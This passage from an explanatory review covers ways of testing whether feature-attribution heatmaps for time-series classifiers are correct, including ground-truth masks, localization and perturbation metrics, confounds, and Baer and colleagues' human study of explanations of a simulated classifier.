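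Every pixel in the coloured patches affects the count equally, so the mask of the patches is also the true explanation of the network. Using this mask as the reference, Zhang and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients depends on its starting image. It failed their test when it started from a black image, a common default, and passed when it started from the images' actual background colour, a very dark grey.

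They also used the network to check perturbation metrics. In one version, they added connections that make the output unpredictable whenever an image contains an unfamiliar colour, as a trained network's output might be. They then ranked attribution methods by a metric that restores pixels step by step, and compared this ranking with the one based on the known truth. The rank correlation was 0.42 without the added connections and 0.02 with them. This supports the worry that such metrics partly measure how a model responds to unfamiliar inputs.

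Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a network built by hand differs from a trained one, so they use it only to find failures. An attribution method that gives wrong explanations for a simple, known network does not work for all networks, but a method that passes this test may still fail on a trained one.

Guidotti (2020), in *Evaluating local explanation methods on ground truth*, also builds classifiers whose reason for each decision is known by design, including some that follow explicit rules. For a time series, such a rule might be "answer A if the average of points 81 to 110 is above zero". Miró-Nicolau and colleagues object that a rule-based classifier can test only explanation methods that work from inputs and outputs. Other methods need the internals of a trained model, which a set of rules does not have.

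Even when the rule is known, a researcher has to decide how to express importance as a number. For tables of numbers, Guidotti uses the gradient. Carmichael and Scheirer point out that a feature can have a negative gradient and still make a positive contribution. For example, if a model's output includes the term (x − 3)² and x is 1, the term adds 4 to the output, but its gradient is −4. A correct explanation in terms of contributions would therefore look wrong if it were compared with the gradient.

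Carmichael and Scheirer instead use models that add up separate parts, each of which depends on only some of the features. Each part's contribution is the number it adds to the output. The parts can be small neural networks trained on real data, so this approach can provide exact answers for a trained model, but only if the model has this additive structure, which ordinary networks lack. In their tests, SHAP did better than the other methods, but all of them became less accurate as the models used more features with more complicated interactions.

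Knowing the rule does not settle every question about whether an explanation is correct, either. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that faithfulness to a model can be assessed in several ways, and that reasonable criteria can rank the same explanations in opposite orders.

### No model at all

Baer and colleagues use no real model. They suppose one whose decision boundary and that of the task are "identical by design", so the true explanation of the data is also the true explanation of the model. They therefore do not need the usual argument that a network's high accuracy shows it has learned the task's boundary.

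The simulated classifier's decision depends on the planted feature and is not calculated from the curve. If the random walk happens to cancel a planted peak, the decision is still "A", although a real classifier that received only the curve would probably get it wrong.

The mask is still a true explanation of the simulated classifier's decisions in the sense that planting a valley in the same window would have made the decision "B", while drawing a different random walk would not have changed it. But there is no answer to which points within the window matter most, because the program plants the pattern as a whole. Researchers also cannot change a few points and observe a new decision, so they cannot calculate perturbation metrics for a simulated classifier. An explanation's correctness can only mean how well it shows where the pattern is.

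In an experiment with people, a known decision boundary lets the researchers know how accurately each heatmap explains the AI. With a trained network, a heatmap that matched the mask could still be wrong about the network. If participants saw such a heatmap and failed to predict the network's decisions, the researchers might wrongly conclude that a correct explanation had not helped.

When a simulated classifier always gives the true label, an explanation can no longer be right about the AI and wrong about the task. The heatmap that highlights the hum is right about the network and wrong about the task, and it is useful because it reveals a fault in the network. The simulated classifier has no such faults, so the experiment cannot test whether explanations help people find them.

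A study with the simulated classifier also cannot separate understanding the AI from understanding the task. Anyone who learns that peaks belong to Class A and valleys to Class B will predict the AI correctly, even if they never think about the AI. If a real model sometimes makes mistakes, a participant who has learned to classify heartbeats correctly will fail to predict some of its decisions. To tell the two kinds of understanding apart, a future study would have to vary the AI's errors and the explanation's errors separately.

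## Setting the correctness of an explanation at a chosen level

In their 2026 experiment, Baer and colleagues defined an explanation's correctness as the share of the highlighted window that overlaps the planted feature. A heatmap is 100% correct if the window covers exactly the feature's time points. They also made heatmaps that were 85%, 70% and 55% correct, and showed each participant only one level.

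### From mask to heatmap

The program starts from the ground truth mask, a block of 30 ones among 170 zeros, and makes the heatmap in three steps:

1. It moves the block of ones to the left or right, with equal probability, until only the chosen share of it still overlaps the feature. At the 100% level, the block stays where it is.
2. It picks 30% of the time points at random and draws a number between 0 and 0.8 for each. It subtracts this number from points inside the moved window and adds it to points outside.
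3. It smooths the result with a Gaussian filter (σ = 1), which replaces each value with a weighted average of that value and its neighbours. The value itself gets a weight of about 40%, the points next to it 24% each, and the points after those 5% each.

For the Class A series whose peak runs from point 84 to point 113, the program moves the window by 9 points at the 70% level. If it moves the window to the right, the heatmap highlights points 93 to 122, and 21 of these 30 points lie on the peak. The other levels, 85% and 55%, are approximate because they would require shifts of 4.5 and 13.5 points. For the 85% level, a shift of 4 points gives an overlap of 87%, and a shift of 5 points gives 83%.

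The noise and smoothing make the heatmap look more like the output of a real attribution method, which is rarely a clean block. On average, scores are about 0.88 inside the highlighted window and 0.12 outside it, so participants can still easily see which part of the curve is coloured. The smoothing also softens the window's edges and fades isolated specks. For example, a lone point outside the window with a score of 0.8 falls to about 0.3.

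Only the position of the window differs between levels. Its length, the amount of noise and the smoothing stay the same, so the heatmaps have the same colour intensity and general appearance. If the researchers had made heatmaps less correct by adding more noise instead, participants might have distrusted the worse ones because they looked messy, or found them harder to read regardless of which part of the series they highlighted.

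The random direction of the shift prevents another shortcut. If the program always moved the window to the right, the highlighted stretch at the 55% level would start near the top of the peak in Class A and near the bottom of the valley in Class B. With a triangular peak, a participant who answered "A" whenever the curve fell across the highlighted stretch would be right about 86% of the time, without looking for a peak. With a random direction, the curve is equally likely to fall across the stretch in both classes, so this strategy would be right only 50% of the time.

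Even a 100% correct heatmap doesn't show which class the time series belongs to. The mask is the same for a peak as for a valley, and the colours run only from low to high importance. Some real attribution methods use positive and negative scores to separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. If Baer and colleagues had coloured peaks red and valleys blue, participants could have answered without looking at the curve. Instead, participants had to look at the curve under the coloured stretch and learn from the feedback that a peak means A and a valley means B.

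### Scoring the overlap

Researchers who evaluate real attribution methods need a localization metric to turn the overlap between a heatmap and a mask into a number. They have several to choose from, and these can give the same heatmap quite different scores. Here is a made-up heatmap for the series of eight points used earlier, in which the feature covers points 4 to 6:

| Time point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
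|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Attribution score | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Precision and recall require a cutoff. If every point with a score of at least 0.6 counts as marked, the heatmap marks points 5, 6 and 7. Precision is the share of marked points that belong to the feature, and recall is the share of the feature's points that the heatmap marks. Both are 2/3 here, because the heatmap marks point 7, which is outside the feature, and misses point 4, which is inside it.

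xaitimesynth's *Evaluation Metrics for Feature Attributions* describes two metrics that don't require the researcher to choose a cutoff. Relevance mass is the sum of the scores inside the feature's window divided by the sum of all scores. In the example this is 2.1/3.0 = 0.70. Relevance rank takes as many of the highest-scoring points as the feature has, and calculates what share of them lie inside the window. The feature has three points, and two of the three highest scores lie inside it, so the relevance rank is 0.67.

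AUC-PR, the area under the precision-recall curve, combines all possible cutoffs. As the cutoff falls, the heatmap marks more points:

| Cutoff | Points marked | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 5, 6 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | 5, 6, 7 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.4 | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

Plotting precision against recall gives a curve, and the area under it (AUC-PR) is at most 1. Where two cutoffs have the same recall, the code in xaitimesynth's *Metrics* keeps the higher precision. The area in this example is 0.96. Random scores would get an area of roughly p, the share of the series that the feature covers, so researchers often rescale the area to (AUC-PR − p)/(1 − p), which is about 0 for a random heatmap and 1 for a perfect one. Here p is 3/8 and the rescaled score is 0.93.

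The same heatmap therefore scores 0.67, 0.70 or 0.93, depending on the metric. Chance levels also differ. When xaitimesynth applied the metrics to random heatmaps for features that covered 30% of each series, relevance mass was 0.30, relevance rank was 0.31 and rescaled AUC-PR was 0.07. A researcher needs to know how long the feature is to interpret a relevance mass of 0.30.

For a block without noise, each level in Baer and colleagues' experiment equals several of these metrics at once. The highlighted window is as long as the true window, so if 70% of the highlighted points lie on the feature, 70% of the feature's points are highlighted. Precision, recall and relevance mass are then all 0.70.

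The added noise changes this for relevance mass. The 170 points outside the highlighted window have low scores, but together they add up to about 20, compared with about 26 inside the window. By this arithmetic, a heatmap that counts as 100% correct in the experiment has a relevance mass of only about 0.55. The other levels come to about 0.49, 0.42 and 0.34. The experiment's percentages therefore describe where the researchers put the window, and can't be compared directly with the scores that papers report for real attribution methods, even if those papers also use a localization metric.

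### Why perturbation metrics cannot be set to a level

Perturbation metrics are more common than localization metrics in practice, so an experiment that set a perturbation score to 100%, 85%, 70% and 55% would be easier to relate to published results. One example of such a metric is the degradation score, which Baer and colleagues used in their 2025 study of synthetic time series. They alter the points of a series one at a time, starting with the points that the explanation ranks as most important, and record the model's confidence in a class after each change. They then do the same starting with the least important points. The score is the average difference between the two sets of confidences:

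DS = (1/m) × Σ (confidence after altering the i least important points − confidence after altering the i most important points)

The sum runs from i = 1 to m, the number of points altered. Suppose a model's confidence falls to 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4 when the three most important points are altered in turn, but only to 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 when the three least important points are. The differences are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, so the degradation score is their mean, 0.33. An explanation with a higher score counts as better.

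The formula allows scores from −1 to 1, but a perfect explanation does not necessarily score 1. If a model is so confident that altering 30 points barely affects it, every explanation of that model scores near zero, including the correct one. A researcher therefore doesn't know which score corresponds to "100% correct" for a given model and series, and so can't construct an explanation that is 70% correct. A simulated classifier also has no output to recalculate when the curve is altered.

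The score also depends on how the researcher alters the points. In their 2025 study, Baer and colleagues tried two common methods, replacing values with zero and replacing them with random noise. They used Integrated Gradients to explain the decisions of one network that had to distinguish a steep rise from a shallower one. With the same explanations, switching from noise to zeros raised the average degradation score from 0.33 to 0.72 for the steep class and lowered it from 0.18 to about zero for the shallow class. In the paper on the software package, Baer lists this sensitivity to implementation choices and the differences between classes as reasons to doubt perturbation metrics as the only test of an explanation.

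In the 2025 study, Baer and colleagues investigated when a metric gives better scores to the explanations of one class than to those of the other, partly by comparing a perturbation metric with a localization metric. They used the eight data sets described earlier, whose classes differ only in the height or length of a feature, and trained two neural networks, ResNet and InceptionTime, on 1,000 series from each. The networks classified at least 90% of 300 new series correctly, except for InceptionTime on the pulses that differed in height, where its accuracy was 72%.

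They then explained the networks' decisions on the new series with three attribution methods: Integrated Gradients, Gradients and Feature Occlusion. Gradients scores each time point by how fast the output changes with that point's value. Feature Occlusion hides parts of the series and records the effect on the output. They scored every explanation with the degradation score and rescaled AUC-PR.

The two metrics hardly agreed. Baer and colleagues calculated the average rank correlation between them for each class in each data set, and it ranged from −0.18 to 0.29. The attributions usually matched the mask better in the class with the taller or longer feature, but the degradation score was higher for the other class in six of the eight data sets. For instance, when ResNet classified waves as tall or low, Feature Occlusion had an AUC-PR of 0.68 for the tall wave and 0.31 for the low one. With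 zeros as the replacement values, its degradation scores were 0.23 for the tall wave and 0.56 for the low one.

This disagreement doesn't show which metric is wrong, because a trained network may use only part of the planted feature, as in the earlier 30-point pulse example. In the data set where a level shift lasted either 30 or 60 points, both networks classified every test series correctly, yet the attributions for the longer shift matched the mask about as poorly as random scores would. Baer and colleagues suggest that the attribution methods focus on the moments when the level changes. A network can measure how long a shift lasts from its start and end alone, so a heatmap that marked only those two places could be correct and still get a low AUC-PR.

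Correlations can also be low when the explanations being compared are of similar quality, because their ranking then depends on small random differences. But that would not explain why the two metrics so often favour opposite classes. A researcher therefore can't infer how well an explanation matches the mask from its degradation score, or the reverse. This limits what the 2026 experiment can show about perturbation metrics. Baer and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether overlap measures the same property as those metrics.

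### What a displaced window still tells a reader

The four levels are equally spaced in overlap but may not be equally spaced in how much they help a participant. The following calculation illustrates this and is not a result from the experiment. It assumes a reader who looks only at the highlighted window and compares the curve's height in the middle with its average height at the two ends. The reader answers "A" if the middle is higher and "B" otherwise.

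The calculation requires a shape for the peak, but Baer and colleagues give its height and length without a formula. Their software offers two candidates, which xaitimesynth's *Components* describes as a triangular peak and a bell-shaped Gaussian pulse. By default, the triangle's base is 3 points wide, and the code in xaitimesynth's *Generators* turns this into a spike at a single point. A spike of height 1 would be obvious on a walk with steps of 0.15, so the experiment almost certainly used a wider peak. The calculation therefore uses a triangle whose base fills the 30-point window. The Gaussian pulse fills its window by default, with a standard deviation of one sixth of the window's length, or 5 points.

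Suppose the peak is a triangle of height 1 and the highlighted window is s points too far to the right. The peak then adds 1 − s/15 to the curve at the middle of the highlighted window, s/15 at its left end, and nothing at its right end. The middle minus the average of the ends is:

(1 − s/15) − (s/15)/2 = 1 − s/10

This is the signal that the reader is looking for. A shift to the left gives the same result, and a valley gives the same number with a minus sign. The random walk adds noise to the comparison with a standard deviation of 0.41, as calculated earlier for the bulge of a 30-step stretch. The reader answers correctly whenever this noise doesn't reverse the comparison, and the normal distribution gives the probability of that:

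| Overlap | Shift in points | Signal, triangle | Accuracy, triangle | Accuracy, Gaussian pulse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% |
| 85% | 4.5 | 0.55 | 91% | 93% |
| 70% | 9 | 0.10 | 60% | 46% |
| 55% | 13.5 | −0.35 | 20% | 14% |

With the triangle, this reader's accuracy falls by 8 percentage points at the first step down in overlap, 31 at the second and 40 at the third. With the pulse, it falls by 6, 47 and 32 points. The shape therefore matters somewhat, but with both shapes the reader does well at 85% overlap, is close to guessing at 70%, and is usually wrong at 55%.

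Two details of the real data make little difference. The package can't draw a perfect triangle with a base of 30 points, so it makes the top two points wide, and the program can shift a window only by whole points. With both included, accuracy is 57% at the 70% level and between 12% and 18% at the 55% level. Normalizing the series changes nothing, because it rescales the peak and the walk together.

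At 55% correctness, the reader does worse than guessing because the highlighted window is centred near the foot of the peak and has one end near the top. The middle of the window is then lower than the average of its ends, so the reader mistakes the peak for a valley. A real participant might see a slope instead. Baer and colleagues note that the less correct heatmaps partly highlight other features, such as trends, that don't distinguish the classes.

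These figures also depend on how the heatmaps are wrong. Suppose the researchers had made 85% of the heatmaps perfect and placed the other 15% entirely away from the feature. The average overlap would still be 85%, but the reader would be guessing on a few series instead of seeing a slightly displaced window on all of them. With the triangle, accuracy would be 92% at an average overlap of 85%, 84% at 70%, and 77% at 55%, instead of 20% at that lowest level.

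A reader who knew how far the window in a displaced heatmap had moved, but not in which direction, could do much better. They could measure the bulge of the curve at both possible locations of the feature, add the two results, and answer "A" if the sum was positive. With the triangle, and ignoring features near the ends of the series, this gives an accuracy of about 96% at the 85% level, 91% at 70% and 95% at 55%. Even the worst heatmaps therefore contain nearly enough information to find the answer, but only for someone who knows how far the window has moved. Baer and colleagues presented the heatmap to participants as showing which time points drove the AI's decision, so participants had no reason to look beside the highlighted window.

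Participants at the two lowest levels predicted the supposed AI's decisions little better than chance. Baer and colleagues say they cannot tell whether those heatmaps gave participants no usable information or drew their attention away from the feature. For the simple reader in this calculation, the highlighted stretch is almost uninformative at 70% and misleading at 55%. Reversing every answer at 55% would raise that reader's accuracy from 20% to 80%, so a participant who received feedback could in principle have learned the reversed rule and predicted most decisions correctly.

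## What confounds a comparison made with a real model

Researchers can also use a real model to test whether more correct explanations help people. They can train a network on heartbeats, explain its decisions with several attribution methods, score the heatmaps with a correctness metric, and check whether people who see the higher-scoring heatmaps predict the network's decisions better. But each stage can add a confound, a second factor that varies along with the one under study, so that researchers can't tell their effects apart. For example, if the highest-scoring heatmaps are also the easiest to read, either property could explain why people did better with them.

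The table lists the main sources of confounding and what happens to each in Baer and colleagues' experiment with a simulated classifier.

| Stage | Possible second cause | In the synthetic design |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Wrong decisions | Removed: the decision is always the class label |
| Explanation method | Errors of unknown size | Removed: the researchers choose the error |
| Metric | Scores that don't match true correctness | Removed: nobody has to estimate correctness |
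| Heatmap | Differences in colour, detail and layout | Held constant: only the window's position changes |
| Person | Knowledge of the subject | Mostly removed: the curves have no subject |
| Person | Following the AI's advice without understanding it | Removed: participants answer before seeing any decision |
| Person | Effort, skill at reading heatmaps, ability to learn | Left: random assignment spreads them across the groups |

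### Errors of the model and of the explanation

A model's mistakes affect how well people predict its output, regardless of its heatmaps. Suppose a network classifies 90% of heartbeats correctly, and a cardiologist who always makes the right diagnosis is asked to predict the network's output. If the cardiologist ignores the heatmaps and gives the right diagnosis each time, the predictions will match only the 90% of outputs that are correct. If the attribution method also tends to produce less correct heatmaps for the network's mistakes, prediction accuracy will correlate with heatmap correctness even though the heatmaps didn't influence the predictions.

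A model's mistakes also mislead people who have to learn its rule from examples. In Baer, Grau and colleagues' 2025 study, InceptionTime classified only 72% of tall and low pulses correctly. Someone learning to predict its decisions could work out the intended rule perfectly and still predict only about 72% of them, and the feedback would contradict the rule in the other 28%.

In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan and Marusich (2020) had people make decisions alone, with an AI's prediction, or with both a prediction and an explanation. The AI's accuracy predicted people's accuracy better than anything else, and the study found no conclusive evidence that the explanations made a meaningful difference. So a study that compares explanations of two models with different accuracy may mostly measure the difference between the models.

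The explanation method adds errors of its own, which can go unnoticed when the model is accurate. Zhou and colleagues labelled reviews positive or negative at random, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in the positive reviews and to "a" in the negative ones, so that only the articles revealed the label. A network trained on these reviews reached over 97% accuracy. Many researchers read a network's attention weights, which set how strongly it draws on each word, as an explanation. In this network, the articles received only 8.6% of the total weight, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words.

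Zhou and colleagues could see this error because they had planted the articles. With real recordings, a researcher would not know that anything was wrong. Suppose a researcher showed cardiologists one of the two conflicting sets of heatmaps that Peter and colleagues got from different software packages, and the cardiologists learned nothing about the network. This could mean that such heatmaps don't help people, or that the package computed them wrongly.

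### How an unreliable metric hides an effect

Without a known answer, researchers have to use a metric's score in place of true correctness. If the metric's errors have nothing to do with people's understanding, the correlation they observe is a product:

r(score, understanding) = r(score, correctness) × r(correctness, understanding)

Suppose that understanding correlates 0.5 with true correctness, which would be a strong effect, but the metric's score correlates only 0.3 with true correctness. The observed correlation between understanding and the score is then 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. Statisticians call this shrinkage attenuation.

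A weak correlation takes many more people to detect. For an 80% chance of finding a correlation r with a two-sided test at the 5% level, a study needs roughly

n = 3 + ((1.96 + 0.84) / artanh r)²

participants. This gives about 29 people for a correlation of 0.5 and about 346 for 0.15. A study with 100 people would miss the weaker correlation about two times in three, and its authors might conclude that correctness doesn't matter.

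The value of 0.3 is assumed but plausible. If two metrics each correlated 0.3 with true correctness and their errors were unrelated, they would correlate 0.09 with each other. That is within the range that Baer, Grau and colleagues measured in 2025 between a perturbation metric and a localization metric.

The metric's errors may also be related to understanding, which is a worse problem because a larger sample doesn't solve it. Suppose a metric gives finely detailed heatmaps higher scores than they deserve, and people find such heatmaps hard to read. Say that the part of the score that correctness doesn't explain correlates −0.3 with the part of understanding that correctness doesn't explain. The observed correlation becomes

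0.15 − 0.3 × √(1 − 0.3²) × √(1 − 0.5²) ≈ −0.10

People would seem to understand slightly less as the scores rise, even though true correctness helps them. If the two parts correlated +0.3 instead, the observed correlation would be 0.40, and the metric would look much better than it is.

More participants also don't help much if a study compares only a few explanation methods, because each method provides only one pair of averages, its score and the level of understanding. However many people take part, the correlation between these averages has to exceed 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level with six methods, and 0.99 with three.

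Baer and colleagues avoid all of this because they set the correctness of each heatmap themselves.

### Studies that compared explanation methods

Before 2026, researchers usually tested whether higher correctness scores go with better human performance by comparing heatmaps from several methods. Three such studies used photographs, and each found little or no link. Because of confounds, it is unclear whether correctness made no difference or the studies could not detect its effect.

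In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) tested 320 lay people on everyday photographs or on photographs of dogs. Each participant saw a photograph, the label a network had given it and the network's confidence, and some also saw a heatmap. Participants then judged whether the label was right. The researchers used three localization metrics to score the heatmaps from two methods, and correlated these scores with participants' accuracy. The correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22 for one method on everyday photographs, and between −0.12 and 0.07 for the other combinations of method and photographs.

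The metrics in Nguyen and colleagues' study compared each heatmap with a box that a person had drawn around the object, so they measured plausibility rather than correctness. Participants could also do the task without the heatmap, by looking at the photograph. One group saw heatmaps from a program that marks whatever object stands out, without using the network. Across the everyday photographs, including some that the team had altered to fool the network, this group judged 72.1% of the labels correctly. People with heatmaps from Grad-CAM, a popular attribution method, got 72.6%, and people with no heatmap got 72.4%. Nguyen and colleagues estimate that knowing the object's class beforehand raised accuracy by about 1 to 6 percentage points, which is more than the differences between these groups.

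The team's method of calculating the correlations causes two more problems. First, they used only photographs that the network had classified correctly, so "yes, the label is right" was always the right answer, and the correlations show only whether better-placed heatmaps made people more willing to accept a label. Second, only about two people judged each photograph with each kind of heatmap, so the accuracy measured for each photograph is very rough. For instance, if the true rate of correct answers averaged 75% and varied between photographs with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, this roughness alone would shrink any correlation by about 40%.

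Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a larger study that dealt better with prior knowledge. Its 1,150 participants learned to predict a network's decisions in one of three tasks: telling huskies from wolves, the leaves of one plant family from those of another, or red foxes from kit foxes. Over three rounds, they saw 15 images with the network's answers, and after each round they predicted its answers for seven new images. In each task, six groups saw heatmaps while they learned, each from a different attribution method, and another group saw none. Colin and colleagues withheld the heatmaps during the tests so that a heatmap could not give away the answer, although Baer and colleagues describe the participants as predicting from the explanations.

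In the husky and fox tasks, the network was wrong on half of the images, so a participant who named the animal would have predicted the network's answers no better than chance. In the husky task, the network relied on the background, such as snow or grass, and heatmaps helped people discover this. After the last round, people who had learned with Grad-CAM correctly predicted 84% of the network's answers, compared with 63% for those who had learned without heatmaps. Some methods also helped in the leaf task, but none helped in the fox task.

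Methods with higher faithfulness scores were not more useful, and the relation may even have been slightly negative. But the methods also differed in the complexity of their heatmaps, which Colin and colleagues measured by how far a standard image format could compress them. In the husky task, the simplest heatmaps were the most useful. A faithful method with complex heatmaps could therefore have done worse than a less faithful one with simpler heatmaps because people found its heatmaps harder to read, as in the calculation that gave −0.10.

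The study also included heatmaps that were unrelated to the network and marked only what stood out in the image. Colin and colleagues conclude from these that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but the evidence is weak. People shown these heatmaps did about 5% worse overall than people shown none in the husky task and 6% worse in the fox task, but 2% better in the leaf task.

Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, compared Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and LIME using data from 166 people, most of whom had degrees in computing. For each of 12 kinds of object, participants saw three photographs with heatmaps, estimated what share of such photographs the network classified correctly, and picked which of six more it would get right. Their estimates of the network's accuracy were off by an average of 18 percentage points with Grad-CAM, 20 with Guided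 Backpropagation and 21 with LIME. However, Guided Backpropagation scored best on four of seven computed metrics.

The heatmaps in this study looked very different. Grad-CAM's were coloured areas over a clearly visible photograph, LIME's cut-out patches over a faint one, and Guided Backpropagation's fine outlines with no photograph behind them. Kares and colleagues showed the original photograph above every heatmap to reduce this difference, but they acknowledge that Grad-CAM may have done best partly because its heatmaps also had the photograph behind them. Which method ranked as most faithful also depended on the metric. Grad-CAM ranked first when pixels were added in order of importance, and Guided Backpropagation ranked first when they were deleted in that order.

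Kares and colleagues also checked, within each method, whether people's estimates were better for objects whose heatmaps scored higher. Higher scores went with better estimates for some metrics and worse estimates for others. These results rest on only 12 kinds of object, and the analysis accounted for differences between people but not between objects. The network's errors could produce such a pattern. If participants guess about 75% for everything, they will be furthest off for objects on which the network's accuracy is unusually low. Any metric whose scores are also unusual for those objects will then seem to affect people's understanding.

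To find out whether correctness itself matters, researchers need heatmaps that are equally easy to read. Baer and colleagues hold appearance constant, but Colin and colleagues would object to doing this in a comparison of methods. They argue that complexity is an important property of an explanation and that removing it is unfair. That is a good argument if the aim is to choose a method for a hospital, because doctors will have to read whatever heatmaps the method produces.

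### Studies that compared right and wrong explanations

Other researchers gave people deliberately right or wrong explanations, which avoids both metrics and differences between methods. In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues had 136 people identify bird species with an AI's help. According to Baer and colleagues' review of these experiments, wrong explanations made participants less accurate, particularly those who were not bird experts. Spitzer, Holstein, Morrison and co-authors (2025) used written explanations in a task about architectural styles. Wrong explanations made people less accurate both while they worked with the AI and when they later worked alone. Baer and colleagues also note that Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024) reported similar harm from written explanations that contradicted the logic puzzles they accompanied.

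These experiments are better evidence that explanations can cause harm than any of the comparisons between methods. But Baer and colleagues point out that the experiments measured how accurate people were with the AI's help, not how well they understood it. Participants saw the AI's answer along with the explanation, so a wrong explanation could lower their accuracy just by making them trust the AI less.

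Suppose an AI gives the right answer 80% of the time and a person working alone is right 60% of the time. If the person always follows the AI, they score 80%. If absurd explanations lead them to ignore half of its advice at random, their score falls to 70%. This drop would look like harm from incorrect explanations, even though the person understands the AI no worse than before.

Spitzer and colleagues found that people's performance fell when they later worked alone. Ignoring advice can't explain the fall, because they had no advice to ignore. It suggests that people had learned something false from the wrong explanations. But what they learned was about architecture, and a person can be wrong about architecture and still predict an AI well. Forward simulation avoids both problems, because participants have to predict the AI and can't follow an answer they haven't seen.

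### What people already know

In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) give a formal argument about when explanations can help people who know nothing about the subject. For an input x, they write f(x) for the right answer and g(x) for the model's answer. A third function, z(x), marks the model's errors and is 1 if f(x) and g(x) differ and 0 if they agree. An explanation can help a person learn about any of the three functions.

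The argument starts from the fact that attribution methods compute an explanation from the model alone. It therefore contains information about g, but none about f beyond what g already provides. There are two cases:

- If the person does not see the model's answer, an explanation can help them predict it, because the explanation depends on g. This requires no knowledge of the subject.
- If the person does see the model's answer, an explanation cannot help them find the right answer or notice an error unless they know something about the subject. Chen and colleagues assume that g(x) is already the best guess at f(x) that the model can offer, so a person without such knowledge can do no better than accept it.

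Their example is an alien who knows no human language and has to sort articles by topic with an AI's help. If a heatmap highlights "basketball" in an article that the AI labels as sports, the alien can learn that the AI connects this string of letters with the sports label. But it can't judge whether the connection makes sense. A person who knows what basketball is can use that knowledge to catch mistakes.

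People's background knowledge can also mislead them. In a set of genuine and made-up hotel reviews, a model used the word "Chicago" as evidence that a review was fake. The word may have been a valid clue, because all the fake reviews were about Chicago hotels, and people who invent a review are less likely to mention details such as a particular street or neighbourhood. Most people would still think the model had made an error.

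Chen and colleagues also tested the role of such knowledge in experiments with people. When they disguised a task so that participants could not use what they knew, participants agreed with the AI more often. They also agreed more when the explanation fitted their expectations. The team says these experiments support the argument but do not directly test the two results above.

In a study with photographs, people's knowledge of the subject lets them predict the network's output without the heatmap, and it also shapes what they expect the heatmap to show. A more correct heatmap may fit those expectations less well. In the husky task, a correct heatmap covers the snow, but most people would expect it to cover the animal. If they then distrust or ignore the heatmap, the study measures the effect of surprise along with the effect of correctness.

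With the synthetic curves, participants are in nearly the same position as the alien. They have no expectations about which curves should belong to Class A, and they don't see the AI's answer in advance. By the formal argument, a heatmap can still help them predict that answer. But the argument covers only what is possible for a person who uses all the available information rationally and whose understanding stays fixed, so it can't be used to predict how much real participants will learn from a series of examples with feedback. Some participants may also bring general habits, such as looking for an overall upward or downward trend, as people usually do with graphs.

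### Confounds that real users face

One could object that an experiment should keep model errors and expertise, because both are part of real use. A cardiologist, for example, uses years of training to judge the output of a network that sometimes makes mistakes. The objection is stronger if, as Chen and colleagues argue, people can catch a model's errors only with knowledge of the subject. An experiment that removes both the errors and the knowledge would then also remove one of the main reasons to give doctors explanations.

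Baer and colleagues accept part of this, writing that expertise could make up for a poor explanation or increase its effect. The bird study suggests that experts suffer less from wrong explanations. We therefore can't expect an effect measured with abstract curves to be the same size for cardiologists.

Even with this objection, studies with real models remain hard to interpret. If cardiologists do equally well with two sets of heatmaps, correctness may not matter, the cardiologists may have relied on their own knowledge, or the heatmaps with higher scores may not have been more correct. To measure how expertise changes the effect of correctness, a researcher would need to vary the two separately, for example by giving both cardiologists and lay people heatmaps with known errors. The objection also doesn't apply to unreliable metrics, since these affect the researcher's conclusions and not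 the cardiologist's work.

### Differences between participants

Even with synthetic data, participants differ in how hard they try, how well they read heatmaps, and how many examples they need to find a pattern. Baer and colleagues assigned people to the four levels of correctness at random, so these differences should not systematically favour one level, but they still add noise. When planning the study, the team assumed that individual scores would have a standard deviation of 17.3 percentage points. With 50 people in each group, the difference between two group averages would then have a standard error of about 3.5 points, so chance alone could easily produce a gap of 5 points.

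Heatmaps can change how hard people try, even when participants are randomly assigned to them. Someone whose predictions keep turning out wrong may give up and start guessing. A low score with poor heatmaps would then reflect lost motivation as well as misleading information. The poor heatmaps would still have caused the low score, but a more patient reader might have learned something from them. Baer and colleagues ran the study online. Participants had to pass a comprehension check before they started, but the team could not verify how much effort they made afterwards.

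Participants can also have difficulty with the heatmap format itself. When the team asked participants what pattern the AI used, 23 of the 200 described only the highlighted areas and no feature of the curve. They may not have realised that they needed to look at the curve's shape under the colour, in which case even a perfect heatmap would have helped them little.

A participant who scores 50% may have stopped trying, misread the heatmap, or looked in the right place without finding the rule, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which. In a future experiment, researchers could include a few curves with a peak or valley too large to miss under a correct heatmap, and tell participants beforehand which shape belongs to which class. Participants who failed on those curves would probably not be trying or not know how to read the heatmap. Those who passed but scored 50% on the main task would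 more likely have failed to learn the rule.

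## What people learned from explanations of a simulated classifier

Baer and colleagues recruited 200 people through Prolific, a website that finds participants for online studies. All of them had at least a bachelor's degree and lived in the UK or the US. They received £3 each, and half of them finished in less than 12 and a half minutes. The researchers randomly assigned 51 people to the 100% correctness group, 51 to 85%, 50 to 70% and 48 to 55%.

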